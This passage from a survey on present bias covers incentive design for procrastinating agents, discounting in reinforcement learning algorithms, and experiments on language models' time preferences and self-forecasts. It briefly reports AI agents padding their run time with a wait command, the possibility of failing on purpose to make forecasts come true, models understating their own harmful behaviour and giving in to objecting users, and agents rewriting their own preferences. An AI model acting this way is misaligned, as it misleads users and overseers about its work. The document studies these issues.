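The best placement of intermediate rewards is even harder to approximate. Even deciding whether the principal can get the work done without paying anything, as Alice's family did, is NP-complete. Any multiple of zero is zero, so an algorithm guaranteed to come within some factor of the lowest cost would have to solve this problem exactly. Tang and colleagues prove related results for three versions of the problem, including one that rules out rewards the agent never collects, so banning these decoys doesn't make the calculation easy.

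Two changes make a good design easier to find. According to Fomin and colleagues, if the principal can make steps harder instead of removing them, a fast algorithm finds a design within a factor of two of the best. If the agent is sophisticated, the principal can quickly find the best set of steps to remove, because the best design is a single route.

### When δ matters

Another way around the difficulty is to study simpler tasks. Akagi, Marumo and Kurashima (2024), in *Analytically Tractable Models for Decision Making under Present Bias*, consider an agent that has T days to reach a target θ and receives a reward R if it succeeds. Progress of x in one day costs xᵅ, where α is above 1, so rushing is expensive. Their model has δ = 1. Akagi and Kurashima (2026), in *Delta Matters*, extend it to any δ up to 1 and still find an exact formula for the agent's behaviour. With α = 2, an agent that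 has m days left after today leaves this share of the remaining work for later:

(δ + δ² + … + δᵐ) / (δ + δ² + … + δᵐ + βδᵐ⁺¹).

Suppose the target is 7.5 units in three days, with β = 1/2 and δ = 1. The agent does 1.5 units, then 2, then 4. It starts if the reward is at least 22.5, but it finishes only if the reward is at least 32, because the last day's work has a cost of 16. If the reward is between 22.5 and 32, the agent works for a day or two and then quits.

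For each δ, there is a threshold for β below which some combinations of target and reward make the agent quit midway. An agent above the threshold finishes any task it starts. Akagi and Kurashima find that the threshold rises as δ falls. By their formula, the threshold for a 100-day task with α = 2 is about 0.54 when δ = 1 and 0.58 when δ = 0.9. An agent with β = 0.55 therefore never quits midway when δ = 1, but it can when δ = 0.9, because it then needs over a fifth more reward to finish than to start. Low patience alone doesn't cause this, since an agent with β = 1 never quits midway at any δ. Combined with present bias, low patience probably leads to quitting because the agent leaves more of the work to the last days, when the cost is high and immediate.

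The best target also depends on δ. A principal who cares only about total progress can set a target that the agent will work toward for a while but never reach, so the agent collects nothing. Akagi and Kurashima find that this works best when β is low and δ is high, since the agent must misjudge its future effort but still care about a distant reward. In the 100-day task with δ = 1, the best unreachable target produces about 54 percent more work than the best reachable one if β = 0.2, but only 5 percent more if β = 0.5. Akagi and Kurashima cite estimates of β between about 0.5 and 0.9 for people, so an unreachable target would add little work for most people in this task.

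They also find that the best way to divide a fixed reward over the task is highly sensitive to δ between 0.90 and 0.99, the range they consider realistic. This is a problem for much of the earlier work, including the graph results above, which fixed δ at 1. With δ = 1, a reward a year away counts as much as one five days away. Two later continuous-time models allow other discount curves. *A Continuous-time Tractable Model for Present-biased Agents* (Akagi, Kim and Kurashima, 2025) derives the best interventions under hyperbolic discounting, and *A Tractable Continuous-Time Model for Designing Interventions for Time-Inconsistent Agents* (Akagi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) continues this work on goals and rewards.

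### Learning and uncertainty

In the basic models, the agent knows every cost in advance and the principal knows the agent's β. The naive agent also never learns, so it can put off the same job ten days in a row and still expect to do it the next day. The payday borrowers in the previous section, however, predicted their own behaviour better after several loans. An agent that learned to distrust a promised reward would stop working for it, so the gains from decoys may not last.

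Some extensions relax the assumption of a fixed, known bias. *Procrastination with variable present bias* (2016) draws a new β at random each day. Depending on the distribution, the worst-case ratio may still be exponential, or it may stay constant because a day with little bias gives the agent a chance to finish. In *The Price of Uncertainty in Present-Biased Planning* (2017), Albers and Kraft assume only that β lies within a known set.

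A principal may also have to learn what works during the task. In *When and Why Hyperbolic Discounting Matters for Reinforcement Learning Interventions*, Moore, Nofshin and colleagues (2025) study an AI system that nudges people towards a goal. They note that how quickly the system learns a good policy depends on how well it models the person. The graph models give little guidance here because they assume the designer already knows the person's preferences.

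## Which training methods produce naive or sophisticated policies?

In the graph models, the researcher sets how present-biased the agent is and how it expects to act later. A trained policy gets both from its objective and learning algorithm, and the developer may not have thought about the bias or the expectations. The two most important features of a training method are whether it discounts exponentially and which later actions it assumes when it values a current action.

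### Three definitions and a theorem

Skalse and Abate define the three types of policy using Vₙ(π), the value of following policy π from some state when discounting starts at step n. The next reward has weight D(n), the one after it D(n + 1), and so on. A precommitted policy maximises Vₙ in any state it reaches after n steps. A naive policy restarts the discounting at step 0 in every state and takes the first action of a plan that maximises V₀. A sophisticated policy also restarts the discounting, but chooses each action to maximise V₀ given its own later actions.

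With exponential discounting, D(n + t) = γⁿγᵗ, so Vₙ = γⁿV₀. Resetting the clock multiplies the value of every plan by the same number, so the best plan stays the same. This is why the three types coincide in Skalse and Abate's theorem.

A low γ therefore makes a policy impatient but not present-biased. In the gym example, an agent with exponential discounting joins only if γ is above about 0.59. Exercising requires only a γ above 0.53, so no value of γ makes the agent pay the fee and then go home. The theorem covers only optimal policies, however. A partly trained policy may start tasks and drop them for other reasons, such as errors in its value estimates.

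### How an objective can become inconsistent

A developer may choose a non-exponential objective on purpose, for example to imitate people, or end up with one as a side effect. Lesmana and Pun (2021), in *A Subgame Perfect Equilibrium Reinforcement Learning Approach to Time-inconsistent Problems*, point out that any change to a consistent objective may make it inconsistent. Adding a penalty on the variance of the final result, which is common in finance, can do this.

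An agent that doesn't know its risk of being cut off can end up with hyperbolic weights. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) builds on a result by Sozou about agents that weight each reward by their chance of surviving to collect it. Such an agent discounts exponentially if the risk is constant and known. If it does not know the risk, and its beliefs about the rate follow an exponential distribution with mean k, it gives a reward at delay t a weight of 1/(1 + kt).

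Such an agent can be consistent. With k = 1, it first gives the next step a weight of 1/2. After surviving nine steps, it should conclude that the risk is probably low and give the next step a weight of 10/11. The new weights are the original ones rescaled, so by Lattimore and Hutter's criterion the agent never changes its plan. It becomes inconsistent only if it forgets what it has learned and goes back to 1/2 at every step.

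A fixed planning window can do more damage. Suppose an agent can collect a prize once, and the prize is worth 1 − 1/k at step k. The agent looks five steps ahead, weights all rewards in that window equally, and ignores later ones. At step 1 it plans to collect at step 6, when the prize will be worth 5/6. At step 2 the window reaches step 7, where the prize will be worth 6/7, so the agent changes its plan. At step 100 it could collect 0.99 immediately, but it waits for the extra 0.0005 or so that it expects at step 105. The agent never collects the prize because it always plans to do so at the end of its window. Lattimore and Hutter's example used a two-step window, and the same problem occurs here with a five-step window.

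An agent with exponential discounting collects the prize as soon as 1 − 1/k² reaches γ. With γ = 0.98, that happens at step 8, when the prize is worth 0.875. A planner whose window ends on a fixed date also collects, but it waits until that date. If the date is step 100, it gets 0.99.

A sophisticated planner with the five-step window would collect too, but the theory doesn't determine when. Suppose it expects that a later self would collect the prize at step 8, 14 or 20 if it were still uncollected. At step 2, all of those steps lie outside the window, so it collects at once and gets 1/2. If it instead expects collection at step 12, 18 or 24, it waits until step 6 and gets 5/6. Both policies are sophisticated. Skalse and Abate prove that under hyperbolic discounting, too, one task can have several sophisticated policies with different values, and that a random mixture of two of them may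 not be sophisticated.

Game-playing programs often search a fixed number of moves ahead. Lattimore and Hutter think serious inconsistency is rare in these programs, presumably because few games keep offering a slightly better prize for waiting.

### A missing discount term

Policy-gradient methods adjust a network's parameters in the direction that raises its expected reward. They often contain a shortcut that might look like a source of present bias. For a discounted return, the correct direction is

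E[Σₜ γᵗ ψ(sₜ, aₜ) Q(sₜ, aₜ)],

where ψ is the change in the parameters that makes action aₜ more likely in state sₜ, and Q is the discounted value of taking that action. The shortcut leaves out γᵗ, so late steps count as much as early ones. Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, found this omission in all eight policy-gradient algorithms in a popular software library. Only one of the eight papers that introduced them mentioned it.

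Nota and Thomas prove that the shortened update need not be the gradient of any function, so it may not be optimizing any objective. In one of their examples, a single parameter controls the choice between actions A and B in every state. Choosing A throughout earns 1, then −2, then 100. Choosing B throughout earns −1, then 2, then −100. With γ = 0, A is better by 2 at the first step and B is better by 4 at the second. The update adds these differences and drives the policy towards B, which is the worst policy by both the discounted and the undiscounted return.

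This is a serious fault, but it is not present bias. Q still discounts exponentially, so the ranking of actions in each state stays consistent. If every state had its own parameters, leaving out γᵗ would change how fast the policy learns in each state but not which action it learns to prefer. The harm in the example comes from sharing a parameter between states. *Classical Policy Gradient* (2019) explains that the shortened update does not properly account for how changing the policy changes which states the agent visits. Nota and Thomas limit their result to the plain update. Complete algorithms add other changes, and methods that leave out γᵗ work well in practice for reasons nobody has fully explained.

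### One formula for three policies

With quasi-hyperbolic weights, the three types of policy need only small changes to ordinary learning. Let Z(s, a) be the exponentially discounted value of taking action a in state s. Present bias marks down everything except the immediate reward r, so the biased value is

Q(s, a) = (1 − β) r(s, a) + β Z(s, a).

Eshwar (2025), in *Teaching Precommitted Agents*, uses this identity in a learning algorithm for the precommitted policy. The same identity also covers the other two types. After each step, the system observes the reward and the next state s′, and moves its estimate of Z(s, a) slightly towards a target:

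| Policy | Target for Z(s, a) | How it chooses actions |
|---|---|---|
| Precommitted | r + γ max Z(s′, b) over all actions b | Highest Q at the first step, highest Z afterwards |
| Naive | r + γ max Z(s′, b) over all actions b | Highest Q at every step |
| Sophisticated | r + γ Z(s′, a′), where a′ is the action it will actually take in s′ | Highest Q at every step |

The naive policy learns from the best possible next action, although it will not always take it, while the sophisticated policy learns from the next action it will take. A partially naive policy would learn from the next action a′ that an agent with true bias β̂ would take.

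Eshwar proves that a precommitted agent needs a special rule only for the first step. The later weights, βγ, βγ² and so on, all contain β, so β drops out and the ordinary exponential optimum is best from then on. In Eshwar's test, a shop has room for two items and β is 0.3. If the shelves start empty, the precommitted policy orders one item on the first day and fills the shelves every day after that.

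If a developer trains a system to maximise a quasi-hyperbolic return counted from the start of each task, and the system can tell the first step from the others, it will be present-biased only at that first step. In a task of a thousand steps, the bias would be almost invisible.

### A task that separates the types

Eshwar, Motwani and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting*, use a small endless task in which all the types behave differently. It has two states, which one can think of as preparing a job and delivering it. While preparing, the agent can work, which pays nothing but always leads to delivery. It can also take a break, which pays 2 but leads to delivery only half the time. Delivery pays 17, and then the agent starts preparing the next job. With β = 0.5 and γ = 0.8, the outcomes are:

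| Agent | What it does while preparing | Payoff with β set to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | Always works | 37.8 |
| Precommitted | Takes a break at the first step, then always works | 36.0 |
| Sophisticated | Works or takes a break, each with probability ½ | 35.0 |
| Naive | Always takes a break | 31.4 |

The naive agent values one break followed by steady work at 19.0 and working immediately at 18.9, so it takes the break. It then makes the same plan the next time it has to prepare. Its actual behavior is worth just under 17 by its own biased measure.

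The sophisticated agent can't settle on always working or always taking breaks. If it expected to work every time from the next step on, it would take a break today. If it expected always to take breaks, it would work today, because it would then lose more by failing to reach delivery. It has no reason to deviate only if it works half the time, because the two actions then have the same value. Skalse and Abate guarantee a deterministic sophisticated policy only for tasks that must end within a fixed number of steps.

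In this task, naive and sophisticated agents behave differently only if β is between about 0.47 and 0.53. Below that range both always take breaks, and above it both always work. Their behaviour alone would usually not show which type a training run had produced.

### Training towards an equilibrium

A sophisticated policy is an equilibrium among the agent's successive selves, since no self gains by deviating while the others follow the policy. If the task has a last step, one can find the equilibrium by working backwards from it:

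πₜ(s) = the action a that maximises Qₜ(s, a), given πₜ₊₁, πₜ₊₂, ….

Lesmana and Pun turn this idea into a learning method called backward policy iteration. Ordinary policy iteration evaluates a policy, improves it in every state, and repeats. It works because each improvement raises the policy's value. With inconsistent preferences, a change that benefits one self may harm another, so the usual proof fails. Lesmana and Pun prove that their method stops at an equilibrium after finitely many rounds. They prefer an equilibrium to a precommitted plan because an equilibrium needs no commitment device and a plan made at the start can become unsuitable as chance events accumulate.

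An endless task has no last step to start from. Eshwar and colleagues instead update two sets of numbers together. W estimates the biased value of each action, and θ holds the scores from which the policy computes its action probabilities:

W(s, a) ← W(s, a) + α[r − (1 − β)γr′ + γW(s′, a′) − W(s, a)]

θ(s, a) ← θ(s, a) + η[W(s, a) − W̄(s)]

Here r′ is the reward for the next action a′, W̄(s) is the average of W over the policy's actions in state s, and α and η are step sizes. W(s′, a′) counts r′ in full because r′ will be immediate when the agent takes a′. Today's self gives r′ a weight of only βγ, so the update subtracts (1 − β)γr′. The second rule makes an action more likely if its W is above W̄(s).

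Eshwar and colleagues give extra weight to immediate reward in every state, whereas the gradient of the biased return does so only in states where the task can start, which favours the precommitted policy. They prove that if their algorithm converges, it converges to an equilibrium, but not that it always converges.

Gan, Hennes and colleagues (2023), in *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting*, treat the agent at each step as a separate decision maker with its own discount factor. They prove that an equilibrium among these decision makers exists but that computing one is EXPTIME-hard, so no algorithm can find one quickly in every case. They also give an algorithm for an approximate equilibrium, in which no decision maker can gain more than a small amount by deviating.

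*Time-Inconsistent MDPs with Entropy Regularization* (Cao and Wang, 2026) studies a version of policy iteration for endless tasks. In each round, every self responds to the policy from the previous round, and a randomness bonus of size λ keeps the responses from switching abruptly. If discounting is strong enough, the policies converge exponentially fast to a unique equilibrium. The paper also gives a two-state example with weak discounting in which the procedure ends up alternating between two policies, even though the equilibrium is unique.

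The task with breaks can produce such a cycle. Without a bonus for randomness, the best response to always working is to take a break, and the best response to always taking breaks is to work. The procedure would alternate between the two forever and never reach the equilibrium halfway between them. A larger λ dampens the swings but moves the result further from an equilibrium of the original task. In Cao and Wang's error bound, a smaller λ reduces this distortion but slows convergence.

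### Turning a naive agent into a sophisticated one

A naive agent can also become sophisticated by observing its own behaviour. *From Time-inconsistency to Time-consistency for Optimal Stopping Problems* (Hu and Zhou, 2024) considers an agent that decides at each date from 0 to T whether to stop. It begins with its naive behaviour. In each later round, it assumes that its future selves will act as they did in the round before, and chooses its best action at each date accordingly.

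The Saturday report from the first section is a stopping problem with T = 3 and β = 1/2. The costs of writing it on the four successive Saturdays are 3, 5, 8 and 13.

| Round | Saturday 1 | Saturday 2 | Saturday 3 | Saturday 4 | Cost paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Wait | Wait | Wait | Write | 13 |
| After one round | Write | Write | Wait | Write | 3 |
| After two rounds | Wait | Write | Wait | Write | 5 |

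In the first round, the agent knows that waiting means writing on the last Saturday, which counts for 6.5, so it writes at once on either of the first two Saturdays. The second round produces the sophisticated policy.

Hu and Zhou prove that the process takes at most T − 1 rounds. The naive agent already makes the right choice on the last two dates, and each round corrects its choice on at least one earlier date. But the agent's results don't necessarily improve with every round. After one round its cost is 3, the same as an unbiased agent's, because it is still too pessimistic about its future behaviour. The second round corrects the forecast and raises the cost to 5.

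The agent also has to know what it would have done on dates it never reached. After the first round, it writes the report on the first Saturday, so it doesn't observe what it would choose on the second. A developer could supply this information by simulating the agent from every date.

### Agents with several discount factors

Fedus and colleagues developed a way to learn hyperbolic values with standard algorithms. It relies on the identity

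1/(1 + t) = ∫₀¹ γᵗ dγ.

A hyperbolic value is therefore an average of exponential values over all γ between 0 and 1. Their network learns the values for a limited set of γ at once and acts on a weighted sum. The earlier formula for quasi-hyperbolic weights is a simple case, with a weight of 1 − β on γ = 0 and β on one higher γ.

Whether this agent is naive or sophisticated depends on the later actions used to compute each exponential value. The identity for values holds for a single fixed policy. If all the exponential values are for the policy the agent actually follows, then acting on their weighted sum makes it sophisticated. But ordinary Q-learning computes the value for each γ using the later actions that are best for that γ. The sum would then combine values from different policies, although the agent can follow only one. Such an agent could be even more optimistic than a naive one,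 which expects to carry out a single plan.

The experiments were not designed to distinguish naive from sophisticated policies. In one, the agent chose a path once and made no further decisions, so it could not reverse its choice. In the other, the hyperbolic agent beat a strong standard agent in 14 of 19 Atari games, but an agent that learned the same set of values and acted on an exponentially discounted one did about as well. The gain seems to come from learning over several horizons, and choosing hyperbolically added no measurable benefit.

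Peysakhovich (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2*, combines two systems, a quick impatient one and a slower patient one that incurs a penalty for overruling it. In one version, the impatient system expects to control all later actions. The combined agent then behaves like an ordinary exponential discounter with a modified reward, so it is consistent. In the other, the impatient system correctly expects a compromise. The combined agent then has no single value function of the usual kind and can be inconsistent or seek commitment, so better foresight doesn't guarantee consistent behaviour.

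### When something else changes the later actions

An agent may also mispredict its own actions even if its preferences never change. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) studies agents whose chosen action is sometimes replaced by another. In one test, an agent crosses a grid to reach a goal and can pick up whisky on the way. The whisky gives a small reward, but afterwards random moves often replace the agent's choices, which makes the goal harder to reach.

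Three of the algorithms they compared differ only in the next action that they use for learning:

| Algorithm | Next action in the target | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The best one | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | One that the policy would choose | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | The one that the agent really carries out | No |

Q-learning and virtual Sarsa value the whisky as if the agent would stay sober. Empirical Sarsa takes into account the moves the agent makes while drunk. An evolutionary method, which compares whole policies by their total reward, also learned to avoid the whisky.

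These differences depend on whether the later action in the target matches the one that the agent will carry out, and the same distinction separates the naive and sophisticated targets for Z. Earlier researchers had attributed the differences to whether an algorithm learns on-policy, about the policy it is currently following, or off-policy, about a different one. That explanation fits Q-learning, which is off-policy, and the usual form of Sarsa, which is on-policy, but not virtual Sarsa, which drinks even though it is on-policy.

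The resemblance to naivety is only in the forecast, because all these algorithms discount exponentially. In an ordinary task, a Q-learning agent predicts its later choices correctly once it has learned the optimal policy. Here the developer can also correct the forecast without a new algorithm, by having the system record the action it chose instead of the random move that replaced it. The effect of the whisky then becomes part of the environment, and Q-learning learns to avoid the whisky.

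### Would such an agent bind its later selves?

In the task with breaks, the sophisticated agent expects 18.0 by its biased measure while preparing a job. If it could take a break now and ensure that it always worked afterwards, it would expect 19.0. It should therefore give up an immediate reward of up to 1 for a device that forces its later selves to work. The naive agent already expects 19.0, so it would give up nothing for the device. An agent with exponential discounting would also give up nothing, whatever its γ. Lattimore and Hutter add that an agent that knows it will soon become myopic for a while may also gain by giving up reward to fix its policy in advance.

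Kurth-Nelson and Redish, who have modelled precommitment, built an earlier agent in which many exponential learners with different discount factors vote on each action. Whether such an agent would bind itself depends on what each learner assumes about later actions. If each learner assumes the agent will take the action that is best under that learner's own discount factor, removing an option never raises the learner's estimate of value, so no weighted sum of these estimates favours commitment. If the learners instead value what the agent will actually do, the patient ones gain from removing a temptation and may outweigh the impatient ones.

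A software agent might be able to go further than a person and rewrite its own policy or preferences. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) studies this kind of change. Eshwar's result about precommitment implies what a sophisticated agent with quasi-hyperbolic preferences would want to write. Its best plan from the next step on is the ordinary exponential optimum, so it would set β to 1 in all its later selves. They would then be consistent and have no reason to reverse the change. The agent would therefore lose its present bias after a single step, provided that the change took little effort and the agent judged it by its present preferences. A naive agent would leave its preferences alone because it believes that its later selves are already unbiased.

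## Do language models show present bias, and can they foresee it?

In the experiments on training methods, researchers chose the discount function. Nobody specifies one for a large language model, which learns first to predict text and then to follow instructions, so researchers have to infer its time preferences from what it writes and does. They have studied its answers to hypothetical money questions, how short-sightedly it acts during a task, and its forecasts of its own behaviour. Of these, only the forecasts can help show whether the model is naive about its own present bias.

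### Hypothetical money choices

Early models looked very impatient. *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?* (2023) put GPT's discount rate at roughly 170 to 220 percent a year. At 200 percent, a dollar received in a year is worth 33 cents today. The rates were higher in languages whose grammar marks the future more strongly. *LLM economicus?* (2024) found that every model it tested discounted money more steeply than people do.

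By contrast, a more recent study found that four language models discounted future money less steeply than people do. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) used a psychological questionnaire with 27 choices between a sum today and a larger sum later to estimate k in the hyperbolic formula 1/(1 + kx), where x is the delay in days. Two small Qwen3 models, a Gemini model and a Claude model had a k of 0.0016 to 0.0025, compared with about 0.013 for people. At those rates, $100 due in 60 days has a present value of $87 to $91 for the models and $56 for people.

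However, the same researchers then varied the later amount until the model's answer changed. With this method, the smaller Qwen3 model (4 billion parameters) had a median k of 0.018, so it was less patient than people.

Written reasoning made this model even less patient. When it reasoned before answering, it often took the money today even if the later amount was 20 times larger, in one case preferring $31 today to $620 in a week. The researchers found a flipping point for only 10 of the 27 questions, compared with 26 without reasoning. In the 8-billion-parameter model, reasoning raised the number from 8 to 12. When the researchers told that model to answer as a heroin patient, it chose to wait on 22 of the 27 questions, although real heroin patients discount about twice as steeply as other people. Some of its answers explained that waiting would help its recovery. The reasoning did not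 always match the answer. The smaller model once argued for taking $14 today and then answered "later".

These measurements are unstable. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) finds that most models' choices do not vary with delay and premium in the regular way that discounting predicts. In one test by Rios-Sialer and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose a long-term investment every time when it was listed second, but 23 percent of the time when it was listed first.

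That test asked 30 models 960 questions each about investing. Each question offered $20,000 in six months or at least $100,000 in ten years, and some set a deadline. If the deadline is one to five years away, only the six-month option pays out in time. The 4-billion-parameter model chose the ten-year option in about half of these cases, mostly because it picked whichever option was listed first. The strongest models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, were right 95 to 100 percent of the time. The test measures whether a model can reason about a deadline, so choosing the ten-year option in these cases is a reasoning error and not a sign of patience.

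Developers and users can also shift a model's time preference. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) compared models' choices under future-oriented and present-oriented prompts. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini, chose later rewards when the prompt favoured the future, but only partly adapted their choices to a person's identity or location. Rios-Sialer and colleagues instead changed the 4-billion-parameter model's internal activity by adding a pattern that separates long-term from short-term answers. This multiplied the odds of a long-term answer by about 3.4, but adding the pattern more strongly damaged the model's writing. The experiment does not show whether the change was in β or in δ.

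Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, ran experiments originally designed for people on several families of models. In tasks about preferences, larger and more advanced models answered more like people, while in tasks about beliefs, advanced large models often answered rationally. Since β is a preference and β̂ is a belief, larger models might have a more human-like present bias and also foresee it better, but results for such broad groups of tasks do not establish either.

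### Why these answers do not reveal β

An impatient agent can be time-consistent. Suppose one agent discounts exponentially with δ = 1/3 per year, and another is present-biased, with β = 1/2 and δ = 0.95. Both would take $100 today over $200 in a year, because the later payment is worth $67 today to the first agent and $95 to the second. If both payments were five years further off, the first agent would still choose the $100, but the second would wait for the $200. If a questionnaire always offers money today, this choice cannot distinguish the two agents.

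A hyperbolic discount curve is also not enough to establish present bias. *Utility Engineering* (2025) offered models a choice between $1,000 now and another sum after 1 to 60 months. A hyperbolic curve fitted GPT-4o's choices better than an exponential one, and the hyperbolic fit improved in larger models. But the early payment was always immediate, so the experiment could not reveal a preference reversal. As the previous section explained, an agent that is unsure how long it will survive can discount hyperbolically and still keep to its plans.

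Erdem and Pobbathi Ashok (2025), in *Artificial Finance*, did estimate β. They asked seven models what sum X in one year, and what sum Y in ten years, would be as good as $100 now. With quasi-hyperbolic weights, 100 = βδX and 100 = βδ¹⁰Y, so

δ = (X/Y)^(1/9) and β = 100/(δX).

Answers of $110 and $259 give β = 1, but a model could produce them by adding 10 percent interest a year. Answers of $100 and $310 give β = 1.13, the value that Erdem and Pobbathi Ashok report for Gemini, which would be a bias towards the future. They also report a δ above 1 for four models. That would require a lower answer for ten years than for one, but the median answers they list are $100 to $110 for one year and $150 to $310 for ten. Those medians put β between 0.94 and 1.13, so they show little or no present bias. The method also assumes that δ is the same in all ten years, because every choice is made today.

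*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) comes closer to a proper test because it moves both payments into the future and checks whether the preferred option changes. But the model chooses only once for each pair of dates. No published study appears to have asked a model to choose in advance and then choose again when the date arrived.

A model also never receives the money. *Paid and hypothetical time preferences are the same* (2020), a study of people, points out that researchers cannot estimate β accurately without a truly immediate option. For a language model, "$100 now" is no more immediate than "$100 in a year", so its answer may reflect what it has learned about people or about interest rates.

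### How models act in long tasks

The preferences in a model's answers to one-off questions may not carry over to its actions. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) compared three models' answers to such questions with their choices in games of up to five rounds. The models gave another player's payoff about as much weight as their own in the questions, but almost no weight in the games.

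Play can look selfish because an agent plans only a short way ahead, so the researchers' statistical model allows for discounting and for an agent that sometimes considers only the next step. But the gap remained in the final round, when there was nothing left to plan for, so short-sightedness can't fully explain it.

Longer tasks show whether an agent, here a language model that uses tools such as a command line, keeps working as long as it should. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked three agents to work on 222 tasks for set periods, from about a minute to 60 hours. On each task's longest period, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 stopped early in 89 percent of runs, with a median of about 30 percent of the requested time. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finished within 5 percent of the requested time in 63 percent of its runs, compared with 4 percent for Fable.

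Stopping early isn't clear evidence of impatience, because Fable also ran over the shortest periods 79 percent of the time. It seems to have worked until it considered the task finished, regardless of how long the user had asked it to work. Stopping early also rarely lowered its score. For each of the three agents, the longest period gave the same score as the shortest on nearly two thirds of tasks and a better one on about a quarter. One exception was a computer-use task on which Fable scored 36 percent when asked to work for 15 minutes and 100 percent when asked for an hour. Using the full time doesn't prove patience either. In 14 of the 158 Astra runs that the researchers could classify, the agent appeared to finish and then ran a command that made it wait.

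Agents may also persist too long. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on 500 real software problems and counted tokens, the units of text a model reads and writes. The models generally used more tokens on problems they all failed than on problems they all solved. In the most expensive runs, they more often went back to view and edit the same files. These agents kept using tokens on problems they could not solve, whereas a naive agent in the graph models quits when the next step requires too much effort.

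None of these experiments measures β, because nobody knows what counts as an immediate cost to the agent. A person dislikes an hour of tedious work while doing it. A model might have been trained to finish quickly, to use few tokens, or to keep trying, and any of these would affect when it stops without making it time-inconsistent.

### What models forecast about themselves

Agents are poor at forecasting how long they will work. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked three agents before each of 222 tasks how many minutes they would need, then compared the answers with separate runs that had no time limit. The median forecast was 15 minutes for all three agents, but the median run took 13 minutes for Fable 5.1, 10 for Astra and 6 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Most forecasts were too high, and they were typically off by a factor of 2.6, 2.9 and 3.8 respectively. By contrast, Bai and colleagues found that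 agents systematically underestimated how many tokens they would use. The correlation between forecast and actual token use was at most 0.39.

Language models tend to be too optimistic about whether they will succeed at a task. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models how likely they were to solve each of 1,140 programming tasks. All the models were overconfident, though most did better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve.

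The researchers then offered each model a series of nine contracts that paid $1 for success and charged $1 for failure. Each model could solve about half the tasks, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average, while a perfect forecaster would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered. Claude Sonnet 3.5 soon learned to accept only about half and made a profit. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many as before and made almost no profit. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their own forecasts, but they accepted bad contracts because those forecasts were wrong. The naive gym member makes a similar mistake when signing up, but misjudges willpower instead of ability.

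Working on a task does not necessarily improve a model's forecast of its own success. On 500 longer software tasks, the Claude Sonnet models that Barkan and colleagues tested became more overconfident as they worked. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) similarly finds that agents judge their chance of success less accurately after seeing a proposed solution than before starting.

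Training can improve an agent's forecasts of its own success. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) rewarded an agent for giving accurate probabilities of success at each step of a simulated task. The average gap between its stated confidence and its actual success rate fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. The agent became good at recognising which tasks it would fail, but was less good at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. In principle, such a reward could teach an agent to fail on purpose to make its forecast come true, much as paying people for accurate forecasts can change what they do. But this agent's success rate did not fall.

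A model's forecasts of its own behaviour are closer to β̂. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured how 12 models behaved in nine tests, including one of how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user objects. They then asked each model to predict how often it would behave this way in different situations. As a control, they asked each model the same question about capable AI agents in general. They also checked how well other models' predictions about themselves matched that model's behaviour. The table gives the average correlation between each set of predictions and the model's actual behaviour.

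| Information provided | Asked about itself | Asked about AI agents in general | Other models' answers about themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

Asking a model about itself therefore gave no better prediction than asking about AI agents in general. Models also understated their own harmful behaviour. Frontier models forecast their own conduct no more accurately than smaller ones, so the rational answers that Bini and colleagues found on belief tasks do not seem to extend to models' beliefs about themselves. Understating their own harmful behaviour resembles naivety, but the error cannot be converted into a value of β̂ because giving in to an objecting user need not involve a trade-off between now and later.

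*Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) gives a reason to expect models to predict their own behaviour poorly, because people have long experience of their own behaviour, whereas a model does not learn from what it does after training. A developer could make up for this by training the model on records of its behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar found that such training can improve the model's forecasts but also changes its behaviour, so the forecasts partly describe the model as it was before the training. Hu and Zhou's agent had a similar problem, since each correction to its forecast changed what it did next.

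Researchers disagree about whether a model has any special knowledge of itself. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Binder and co-authors in which models trained to predict their own behaviour outperformed other models trained to predict it. Critics reply that models are better at predicting models similar to themselves, and a model is most similar to itself. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026), training made models better at predicting how changes to a prompt would affect their answers, but the paper does not treat this as evidence of special self-knowledge. The source of the knowledge doesn't matter for β̂. A model that foresees its bias only because it knows how AI models usually behave still counts as sophisticated, though it would mispredict any bias that is unusual among models.

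### A test for β and β̂ in a model

To measure both parameters, a researcher needs a choice made in advance, a forecast of the later choice, and the later choice itself, as in the transcription experiment with people. No published study appears to have run this test on a language model. For example, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko compared forecasts with actual runs but did not ask the agents how long they wanted to work.

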